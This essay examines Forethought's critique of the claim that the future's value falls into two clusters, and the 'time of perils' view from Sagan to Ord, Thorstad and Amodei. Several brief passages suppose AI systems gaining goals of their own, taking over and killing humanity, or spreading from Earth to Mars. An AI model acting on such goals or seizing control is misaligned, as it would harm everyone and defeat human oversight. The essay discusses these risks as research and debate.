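Forethought uses the name Dichotomy for a claim about the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. The claim is that the distribution of that difference is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take", with one cluster of futures at low or near-zero value and another at high value. If so, people can change only the odds of ending up in one cluster or the other.

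Dichotomy is much stronger than premise 3, which says only that middle outcomes of advanced AI are unlikely. Dichotomy would be false if people could create a stable, mediocre world order by choosing to, even if they probably never would. Dichotomy also covers all beings, everywhere, for as long as civilisation lasts.

The idea goes back to a remark by Bostrom in 2013. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had argued that people who care about the far future should seek lasting improvements of every size, not only try to prevent existential catastrophes. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones", and less useful if they vary continuously. He thought extinction was "quite dichotomous", but allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously in some scenarios, and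 that the long-run outcome might then vary in the same way.

Dichotomy matters to Bostrom because it supports Maxipok, his rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe can leave people alive, so survival alone isn't enough. If all OK outcomes are about equally good, there is little point in choosing among them, and anyone who wants to help the long-term future should try to make reaching one more likely.

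### Two ways to improve the future

To test Maxipok, Forethought splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let V be the value of the future and C the event that an existential catastrophe happens. For any action x, define

P_x = P(not C | x)

K_x = E[V | not C, x]

P_x is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if someone takes action x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for a baseline action b, in which the person wastes the time or money.

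If a catastrophe has zero value, the expected value of the future is P_x K_x with the action and P_b K_b without it. The action's overall impact, ΔEV_x, is the difference between them. Adding and subtracting P_x K_b gives

ΔEV_x = P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term, (P_x − P_b)K_b, is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, P_x(K_x − K_b), is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

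Forethought uses an example about a world government to show that reducing the risk of extinction can conflict with improving the future if humanity survives. In its example, small terrorist groups have gained the ability to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and there is a 1% chance that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

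Let the value of a surviving future without the world government be 1. Then P_b = 0.99 and K_b = 1, while P_x = 1 and K_x = 0.95. The existential impact is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01

and the trajectory impact is

1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The world government lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04, from 0.99 to 0.95. Someone who follows Maxipok would still support it, because it makes an OK outcome certain. With a 5% loss of value, the world government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

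If Dichotomy is true, this case can't arise, because no action could lower the value of a good future by 5%. To get from Dichotomy to Maxipok, Forethought also assumes that people can meaningfully change the probability of the catastrophe cluster, and that differences in value within each cluster are very small compared with the difference between the clusters.

The two assumptions need to hold together, because the clusters have to be narrow compared with the change in risk that people can achieve. Suppose all good futures have values between 0.98 and 1. An action that lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points then adds about 0.1, far more than anyone could gain by improving a good future. But if nobody can lower the risk by more than one point, prevention adds only about 0.01, and moving from the bottom of the good cluster to the top could add nearly twice as much.

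### Whether good societies converge on the best

Bostrom also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach "the optimal track" over time. Forethought takes this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% of it. It compares this to a planet's gravity. An object that comes close enough falls into orbit or hits the planet, while one that stays further away escapes, and nothing stays in between.

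Forethought's main counterexample is an immortal dictator with total power. He would face no rivals, so competition wouldn't push society toward any particular form. He might learn what is morally best and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he could avoid hearing them. The value of his world could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best.

Economics offers a subtler argument for convergence. Suppose a person's preferences follow the formula

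U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral aims. Each extra unit she spends on herself adds less than the one before, but each unit she spends on moral aims adds about the same. For example, let U = 100 ln(x) + 0.01y. An extra unit adds 100/x if she spends it on herself and 0.01 if she spends it on moral aims, and the two are equal when x is 10,000. If she has 20,000 units, she gives half to moral aims. If she has a million, she gives 99%. Even a weak wish to do good would therefore decide how a very rich civilisation used most of its resources.

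The weakness of this argument is that selfish and mistaken aims can also have steady returns. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. One person's wish to be the richest fades once she has overtaken everyone, but if many people share that wish, together they will always want more. People who sincerely try to do good might spend everything on "endless temples to their favoured god".

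A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, offered a reason to expect some convergence. Some people want to do whatever is right, while others want something specific, such as helping chickens. People in the first group would pool their evidence and arguments, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that their beliefs about what is right would then grow closer. They would therefore build similar futures, regardless of what is actually good. This argument works only if such people hold most of the power. The best-known of these theorems also assumes that people have the same prior beliefs, which seems unlikely in ethics.

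### Whether value has an upper limit

Dichotomy could also be true if good futures are easy to reach because value has a ceiling. Let v_i(o) be the wellbeing of individual i in outcome o, with zero for anyone who never exists in it. A bounded version of utilitarianism gives the outcome a value of

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + v_n(o))

where n is the number of possible individuals and f always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises steeply from zero and then flattens as it approaches 1.

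This fits some common intuitions. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live at any one time, free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Animals suffer little, and the natural world has been restored. Few people would give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But this intuition supports Dichotomy less than it seems to. If extinction has zero value, refusing the gamble implies only that the utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best possible future, while Dichotomy requires its value to be close to that of the best.

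The ceiling must also be at the right height. Suppose that all lives so far add up to one unit of wellbeing, that a long utopia on Earth would bring the total to 100 units, and that a civilisation spread across many galaxies would bring it to a million. Let value be tanh(S/k), where S is total wellbeing and k sets how soon the curve flattens. The results are as follows.

| k | Value of lives so far | Value with a long utopia on Earth | Value with a galactic civilisation |
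|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% of the limit | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

In the first row, the world has already achieved nearly all the value it can, so extinction would mean losing very little. In the last, even a utopia on Earth is almost worthless compared with what is possible, and futures of intermediate size fall in between. Only the second row roughly matches Dichotomy.

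A ceiling on total value would also have the odd consequence that how much good an act does depends on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If there are very many aliens, people on Earth can change total wellbeing only slightly, and over such a small range value rises nearly in proportion to the wellbeing added. Someone who accepts the ceiling should then act much as if it didn't exist.

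The most serious problem concerns futures that are worse than nothing. Imagine that people or machines use all the resources of the solar system to sustain a huge number of beings in extreme pain. A new technology would end this painlessly with probability p, but would otherwise make it ten times as large. If ten times as many victims make the future ten times as bad, using the technology is better only when

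10(1 − p) < 1

or when p is above 90%. (Forethought prints the condition as p below 0.1, which swaps the two results.) If that seems about right, badness keeps growing with the number of victims and has no lower limit. Bad futures would then spread out over a long range below zero, and people could do a great deal of good by making a terrible future somewhat less terrible.

Forethought adds that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia in one solar system is near the upper limit of value, and there is no lower limit, a universe devoted to suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a universe would make the expected value of human survival negative. This view would therefore give people a reason to hope for extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok implies.

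The same commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that vast numbers of future beings would have lives not worth living, because those who could end their lives would do so. The commenter made an exception for suffering created deliberately to threaten altruists. But farm animals cannot choose to die, and digital beings might not be able to either. The argument requires a probability of only about one in 10²², so it could hold even if such a future is very unlikely.

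### Whether the best use of resources far exceeds the rest

Even if value has no ceiling and societies don't converge, Dichotomy might still be true if one way of using matter and energy is vastly better than almost all the others that people are likely to choose. Forethought calls this idea "extremity of the best" and the ideal product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computer hardware produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that made only valorium would be enormously good, and almost any other would be close to worthless by comparison.

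Forethought's exact version of "extremity of the best" starts with a forecast of how much value people will produce per unit of resources. Forethought averages this value over good uses that are less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile, and separately over uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best. The claim is true if the first average is less than a thousandth of the second.

Whether the value of the future falls into two clusters depends on how future people are likely to use resources, and some of them will be trying to do good. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't prove that there are two clusters. General Motors makes cars even though almost no arrangement of matter is a working car.

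Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought him such ecstasy that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Fyodor Dostoevsky said much the same about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports suggest that the best experiences are far better than others, but the survey's factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand.

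Research on perception points the other way. People's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. Each doubling of the stimulus would then add only a fixed amount of pleasure. Forethought notes that this might apply only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even if holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

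Forethought also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, with the remaining time neutral. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so someone who prefers the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human one. Most people would probably choose the ten years, or at least hesitate, but they may not be able to imagine what they would give up. Evolution didn't select for maximum happiness. It made terrible pain easier to cause than great joy, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other minds might be capable of joy as intense as our worst pain.

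The issue is even harder to settle if pleasure isn't the only thing that matters. Nobody knows how to tell, for example, whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. Forethought remains agnostic about extremity of the best but rejects the other two supports, so extremity of the best is the strongest of the three in its view.

### Dividing the universe

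Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, different groups may use different shares of the universe in different ways. If a share s goes to groups that produce valorium and the rest goes to uses a thousandth as good, the future achieves

s + (1 − s)/1000

of its possible value. With a share of 30%, that is just over 30%. The value of the future can therefore fall anywhere between the two clusters, depending on who controls what. Convergence wouldn't prevent this unless nearly every group converged, and a ceiling on value wouldn't either if some groups created great suffering.

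Forethought thinks such a division could last. Stars are so far apart that attackers would struggle to hit their targets, and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If a weaker group can hold its star system against a much stronger one, the first settlers might keep their territory indefinitely. Giving better moral views slightly more influence before settlement begins would then slightly improve the whole future, even if it prevented no existential catastrophe.

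The commenter who doubted the argument about suffering thought that division could support Dichotomy instead. With a vast number of independent groups, good and bad choices would average out, so most surviving futures would have about the same total value. Suppose the groups are equal in size and each has a 50% chance of producing valorium. The share that do has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points with four groups, but only half a point with 10,000. With 10,000, the share is almost certain to be between 48% and 52%. Futures would then fall into two clusters, one for extinction and a narrow one for survival.

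This is a good objection to the claim that division must fill the middle. But it depends on the groups' choices being independent, and settlers from a few powerful countries or companies might share the same mistakes. If their common history gave every group a 20% chance of choosing well in one future and a 60% chance in another, the two futures would be far apart in value. People could also move the cluster by improving each group's chance. Raising it from 50% to 60% would raise the value of the future by about 10% of the maximum possible, which Dichotomy rules out.

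### Uncertainty about the theories

Nobody can be confident about convergence, ceilings or valorium. Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between two theories of the future's value, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On the first, the value is always below 0.1 or above 0.9, while on the second it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Her overall forecast gives a 40% chance to values between 0.1 and 0.9, so it doesn't satisfy Dichotomy even though she takes Dichotomy seriously.

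Forethought warns that this argument is "too quick", because the amount at stake may differ between the two theories. If the best future is worth 1,000 units on the first theory but only one unit on the second, every outcome on the second theory belongs at the bottom of the shared scale. The choice of scale therefore changes the shape of the overall forecast, as it did with the S-shaped curve earlier. The 40% in the middle moves into the low cluster, and the forecast has two clusters again.

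Forethought tests whether this rescues Dichotomy by checking each support in turn. It argues that even if good societies don't converge, there could be an objective moral truth that powerful people ignored, so a lack of convergence wouldn't show that less is at stake. It also considers five ways to put moral theories on a common scale, such as giving each the same distance between the best and worst possible outcomes. None of them makes the best futures worth more under a view that puts a reasonable upper limit on value than under one that sets no limit.

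The rescue does work for extremity of the best under two of the five methods, one giving each theory the same variance across outcomes and the other giving a familiar difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe today, the same importance in each theory. However, these methods also give enormous weight to even more extreme theories. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the theory that the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than ordinary ones, 1% to a factor of 100,000 and 0.1% to a factor of ten billion. Multiplying each factor by its probability gives 100, 1,000 and ten million. The least likely theory contributes the most to the expected value, and a still more extreme one could contribute even more. The expected value may then have no finite limit, which Forethought takes as a sign that such methods go wrong.

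Division is the better of the two general objections because it doesn't require comparing moral theories. A forecaster who was certain of extremity of the best would still have to ask how much of the universe would go to valorium.

### Replies in defence of Maxipok

Maxipok could also be right for a reason that doesn't depend on Dichotomy. Perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade over time, and only extinction is permanent. Forethought points out that this would support the narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. An AI takeover that killed everyone might not break that rule, because the AI systems could continue the civilisation. So people who accept this argument would have less reason to work on alignment.

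Forethought also thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with earlier versions to check that its goals hadn't changed. A dictator who seized power for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, and then use advanced AI to stay in power forever. The commenter who raised the point about many groups was less sure, because an AI system would keep learning, and new evidence might change how it understood the concepts in its goals.

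Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that Forethought had argued against too strong a version of Maxipok. On the page *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he describes Maxipok as a heuristic that will sometimes give the wrong answer. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample such as the world government doesn't refute it. To replace it, critics would need to show that people would do better by following another rule.

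In a comment in *Against Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He thinks most kinds of lock-in that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise be, and so would count as existential catastrophes. For instance, if the world government reduced the future's value by 95% instead of 5%, people following Maxipok would already oppose it. He accepts exceptions, such as a universe shared equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

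Forethought's example doesn't refute this version, but the version depends on how often lock-in moderately reduces the future's value, and nobody has good evidence about that. Cotton-Barratt's position is fairly close to Forethought's. His earlier post *Beyond Maxipok* calls avoiding existential risk necessary but not sufficient for a good long-term outcome, and recommends also preparing the world to reflect carefully on what to do next.

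Another commenter defended Maxipok on practical grounds. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. So a rule that many governments could follow might do more good than a more accurate rule that divided them.

### What Dichotomy means for the leaders' claim

The company leaders mostly talk about people's lives over the coming years and decades, whereas Dichotomy is about the total value of the future. Either claim could be true while the other is false.

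| Imagined future | Human welfare this century | Share of the possible long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone by 2040 | None | Near zero |
| Everyone on Earth becomes rich and healthy, but later settlers waste the other star systems | Very high | Near zero, if value has no low ceiling |
| Everyone becomes rich and healthy, and half of the later settlers use their resources well | Very high | About half |
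| Decades of unemployment and inequality end in a society that converges on the best | Middling | Very high |

If only the first three futures were possible, human welfare this century would be either zero or very high, as in the two-outcome defence, but the third future would make Dichotomy false. If only the first and last were possible, Dichotomy could be true even though the promise of abundance within a decade or two was wrong. So Forethought's case against Dichotomy doesn't refute the leaders, who could also be wrong even if Dichotomy is true.

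Some versions of Dichotomy would undermine the leaders' distinction between the good outcome and the bad one. If extremity of the best is true and value has no ceiling, a world with cured diseases and plenty for all could belong in the same cluster as extinction, because both would fall so far short of a universe full of valorium. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) takes a similar view without relying on two clusters: he thinks that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

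The two claims would be closest together if value had a low ceiling, because the common-sense utopia, which resembles the abundance the leaders promise, would then be near the top on both measures. Even then, a rich society in which nearly every human lived well could be worse than extinction in total value if it created great suffering, for example among digital minds.

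## A dangerous passage followed by plenty

In a related story, humanity goes through a short period of high risk and, if it survives, reaches lasting safety and abundance. Philosophers call the dangerous period the time of perils. The story suits people who both warn of doom and promise abundance, because the warning covers the next few years or centuries and the promise what comes afterwards.

### From Sagan to Ord

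By 1978 the astronomer Carl Sagan was calling the present a period of "technological adolescence". In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, he argued that a single radio message from another civilisation would show that a species can survive this stage, since the senders must have done so. He hoped the message might also explain how to manage the "passage through adolescence to maturity". But if a thorough search found no signals, he thought the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters.

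Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*. He imagined the same history unfolding on many worlds, where science suddenly gives a civilisation the power to save and take lives on a vast scale. Some civilisations set limits on their own actions and survive, while others perish.

MacAskill (2020) recounts in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* how the philosopher Derek Parfit took up the idea. Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. In a 2015 talk, he suggested that the danger would pass once people had settled other planets, because a disaster such as an asteroid strike could then no longer kill everyone.

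MacAskill distinguishes this view from the view that a new technology, probably AI, will bring lock-in. Lock-in could decide the whole future even if the risk of extinction were low. He also doubts that the present is the most influential time in history, meaning the time when a given amount of resources can do the most good. He could be right even if the risk is high now, since people might have no good way to reduce it.

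In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. One of his examples is the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American ships were dropping depth charges around it, and its captain had no radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. He ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, the consent of those two officers would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was also needed, and he refused. If humanity can stop relying on such luck, Ord expects "a vast and extraordinary adulthood".

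In a 2019 talk about the book, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six. Natural causes account for at most about one in 10,000. He thought humanity couldn't survive many centuries at the one-in-six level, so its first task is to reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low. People would then take time to work out which future is best before trying to achieve it. On Ord's account, survival makes a very good future possible but doesn't guarantee it.

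The comparison with growing up makes a safe ending sound more natural than it is. Biology drives teenagers to mature, and billions of people have done so before them. Humanity has no such built-in process, and nobody has yet found another civilisation that matured.

### Amodei's rite of passage

*The Adolescence of Technology* begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation, and she says she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity now faces the same test. He describes his earlier, optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as the dream of a civilisation that had "made it through to adulthood", and the new, pessimistic one as an account of the dangerous passage that comes first.

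To explain the danger, Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere around 2027. They think and act about ten times as fast as everyone else. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

- **Autonomy:** the AI systems may have goals of their own and the power to impose them. Amodei denies that this is inevitable, but considers it a real risk because training is complicated and can go wrong in ways that nobody notices.
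- **Misuse for destruction:** AI could give a disturbed loner the skills of an expert virologist. At present, few people have both the ability to release a plague and the wish to do it.
- **Misuse for seizing power:** a government or company could use AI for surveillance, propaganda and armies of drones that never refuse an order.
- **Economic disruption:** even peaceful AI could cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth in very few hands.
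- **Indirect effects:** a century of progress in a decade could bring problems that nobody foresees, such as unhealthy dependence on AI or a loss of purpose.

Amodei says he doesn't mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood" about any of these. But he calls humanity's odds "good" if people act decisively and carefully, and he sees "a hugely better world on the other side". At the end he imagines the same story on thousands of worlds. Each species that survives nuclear weapons meets its "hardest and final challenge" when it learns to build thinking machines. He mentions only two outcomes there, in which the species either goes on to "the beautiful society" of his earlier essay or succumbs to "slavery and destruction".

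Amodei expects the hardest part to come in the next few years, whereas his predecessors Parfit and Ord thought in centuries.

### How a falling risk creates two clusters

If the risk of extinction in century i is rᵢ, the chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

With a constant risk of 20% per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the risk is instead 20% in the first century and 0.01% in each later one, the chance is 0.8 × 0.9999⁹, or about 80%. If humanity survives that first century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries.

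| When humanity ends | Constant 20% risk | 20%, then 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| In the first century | 20% | 20% |
| Centuries 2 to 10 | 69% | 0.1% |
| Centuries 11 to 100 | 11% | 0.7% |
| Centuries 101 to 1,000 | Almost 0% | 7% |
| Centuries 1,001 to 10,000 | Almost 0% | 43% |
| Later | Almost 0% | 29% |

Both forecasts start with the same high risk of disaster this century, but only the one in which risk later falls has two clusters. That fall creates the second cluster by making it very unlikely that humanity survives this century but ends soon afterwards.

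The table's ranges grow tenfold, which makes the second cluster easy to see. On a scale with equal steps, that cluster would be a long, nearly flat stretch with no peak, because the chance of humanity ending in any particular later century is at most 0.008%. But the gap appears on either scale, because humanity has less than a 1% chance of ending between the second century and the hundredth.

A later risk of 0.01% equals Ord's upper estimate for natural disasters alone, so it leaves little or no room for risk from war, engineered diseases or AI unless people also learn to prevent natural disasters. In his talk, Ord considered an even lower risk of one in a million per century, at which humanity would last about a million centuries on average. He thought people could do better if they kept reducing it. For example, if the risk started at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have about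 a 65% chance of never going extinct.

These figures measure only how long humanity lasts, not whether its future is free or prosperous.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad asks what survival would be worth if the risk never fell. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

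v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

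Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save.

The pessimist's argument fails even if life improves over time. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000v at 0.2%.

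The time of perils changes this result. Let the dangerous period last N centuries, and let V_SAFE be the value of the future once it ends. The gain from cutting this century's risk by f becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ f V_SAFE

The first part is always smaller than v, so any large gain has to come from the second. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, cutting this century's risk by 10% has the following value, in centuries of human life.

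| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives the 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give it for 0.01%.)

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Each can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first has a 64% chance of getting through, so it makes sense to spend a lot on safety. The second will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

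The passage therefore has to be short, and the risk after it has to be very low. Amodei's version is easily short enough, because he expects the worst of the danger within years. But reducing the risk from 20% to 0.01% means dividing it by 2,000, and Thorstad wants an argument for so large a fall. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will be even more powerful, which by itself suggests that the risk will rise.

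Thorstad's objection weakens claims about the distant future more than promises about the next few decades. Even with a constant 20% risk per century, humanity has an 89% chance of surviving the next 50 years, long enough to cure many diseases and make people much richer. A leader could honestly predict such plenty without believing it would last. Amodei's argument does depend on the risk falling, because he calls AI the final challenge.

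### Whether the fall is surprising

A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that a return to low existential risk is about as plausible as high risk from now on. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. If it is high now, the surprising change has already happened. The commenter asked readers whether, if they woke from a frozen sleep in the 41st century, they would really expect the world to be as perilous as it is today.

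Another commenter pointed out that anyone who woke up would already know that humanity had survived. Suppose the sleeper had given equal odds to the two forecasts in the earlier table. Humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 centuries if the risk stays at 20%, and an 80% chance if it falls. On waking, the sleeper should therefore be almost 99% sure that it fell. People today don't have the evidence of those 20 centuries, so if they start with equal odds, their odds are still even.

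The second commenter also listed other patterns, such as a risk that keeps rising or one that goes up and down for thousands of years. The first commenter admitted overlooking the up-and-down pattern, but still thought that nobody could dismiss a time of perils as wildly improbable before looking at the evidence. That seems right, and it weakens any claim that the fall in risk would need a miracle, though it doesn't explain what would cause the fall.

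### Better institutions, more wealth and other planets

Ord relies mainly on better norms and institutions. He compares humanity to a single person who can acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague and uses unity to show how limited the effect might be. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a world government that cared about everyone equally, it would seek to protect twenty times as many people. That increase is far smaller than the reduction in risk that pessimists need. For India and China, each with over 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

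This calculation measures a government's motive to prevent disaster, not its success in doing so. A treaty that reliably eliminated one type of weapon could remove nearly all the risk from that weapon, even if the signatories were only slightly more motivated than before. But Thorstad is right that someone has to describe such institutions and explain why they would last for thousands of years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason for the risk to fall. In his model, the risk at time t is

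δₜ = δ Cₜ^ε Hₜ^−β

where Cₜ is the output of consumer goods, Hₜ is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, a society that produces ten times as many goods and a hundred times as much safety cuts its risk to a tenth. Aschenbrenner expects rich societies to choose something like this, because they gain little from extra goods and have a great deal to lose. The risk may rise for centuries before it falls.

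On this account, plenty comes before safety and helps to pay for it. Thorstad considers it among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has doubts. Pessimists worry most about engineered diseases and AI, and these dangers grow more with technology than with consumption. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. And even if a rich society ought to spend enough on safety, individual countries may leave the cost to others.

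One commenter was more hopeful, because engineers have made aircraft and computers far more reliable. But Ord, like Yudkowsky, stresses that existential risks "allow no second chances", so people would have to find the flaws in advance or learn from smaller disasters.

Settling space could help if a disaster in one place left the others unharmed. If humanity had five settlements, each with an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance that all five would perish in the same century would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if each settlement had an independent 20% chance per century of releasing something that killed everyone in all five, the chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% for a single settlement.

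Thorstad thinks the worst dangers are more like the second case. An asteroid can't hit Earth and Mars at once, but an AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars, and terrorists could carry a disease there. Settlements many light-years apart might have years to prepare, but people won't build them for many millennia. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of space, though Rendall too suspects that humanity is "stuffed" in the long run without "a real game-changer".

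### Whether advanced AI ends the danger or prolongs it

For AI company leaders, AI itself is the obvious way to end the time of perils, but Thorstad does not assess this possibility. In a footnote he mentions Bostrom's idea that AI could bring civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but says the question is too complicated for his paper. His case against the time of perils is therefore incomplete on the question those leaders would want answered. Bostrom has called superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether humanity succeeds or fails.

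An aligned superintelligence could plausibly reduce other risks far more than better voting systems or a colony on Mars could. It might also do so quickly, shortening the dangerous period. But it would have to remain aligned through every upgrade and be able to restrain people who build dangerous AI systems.

Amodei is less sure of this protection than the phrase "final challenge" suggests. He hopes people can use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent later problems, but adds that this "is not guaranteed". He also doubts that good AI systems would always keep bad ones in check, because companies train their systems in similar ways and many could fail together. In biology he expects attackers to have the advantage, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. He thinks future technology might reverse this, but doesn't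 count on it.

Even a small danger would rule out lasting safety if it persisted. If AI that anyone can use left a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that ended civilisation, it would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving ten centuries. To match the later risk of 0.01% per century, the yearly chance would have to be about one in a million.

The effect of faster research depends on whether danger comes from time spent at risk or from each new invention. Suppose humanity still has to get past ten dangerous inventions, which might include several generations of AI, and each carries a 5% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving all ten is about 60%, whether they arrive over a thousand years or over ten. AI that speeds up research would then shorten the passage without making it safer. If the faster pace also left people less prepared and doubled each risk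 to 10%, the chance of survival would fall to about 35%.

Speed could still help if the number of dangerous inventions is limited, as one commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected. Humanity would then get past the last of them sooner and spend less time exposed to older dangers such as nuclear war. If the number is unlimited, faster invention by AI only brings the next danger sooner. OpenAI's recent proposal to require proof of adequate safeguards before each increase in capability fits a series of dangers better than a single dangerous passage.

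### Amodei's risks after the passage

Amodei's five risks don't all end when humanity survives.

| Risk | What survival would show | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI has not destroyed or enslaved humanity so far | A new system could turn out misaligned |
| Misuse for destruction | No attack has killed everyone | AI could still help the next attacker |
| Misuse for seizing power | Very little | Permanent dictatorship |
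| Economic disruption | Very little | Mass unemployment and extreme inequality |
| Indirect effects | Very little | Dependence on AI and loss of purpose |

The risk of dictatorship is the hardest to fit into a story of danger followed by safety. Amodei fears that the world could split into "autocratic spheres", as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Several powers would each have advanced AI, and none could conquer the others, but each could repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. Humanity would survive, perhaps for a very long time if this order became locked in. Amodei would presumably count this as "slavery", so the bad side of his final choice includes some futures in which humanity is quite safe from extinction.

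Economic disruption is hard to place in either the dangerous period or the plenty that follows. Amodei suggests AI could raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, but he also predicts it could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He worries about an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. His remedies include better data on job losses, companies that use AI to do more instead of cutting staff, and higher taxes on the rich. He describes them all as ways "to buy time", because "in the end AI will be able to do everything". The pressure on jobs would therefore be greatest after humanity gets through the dangerous years.

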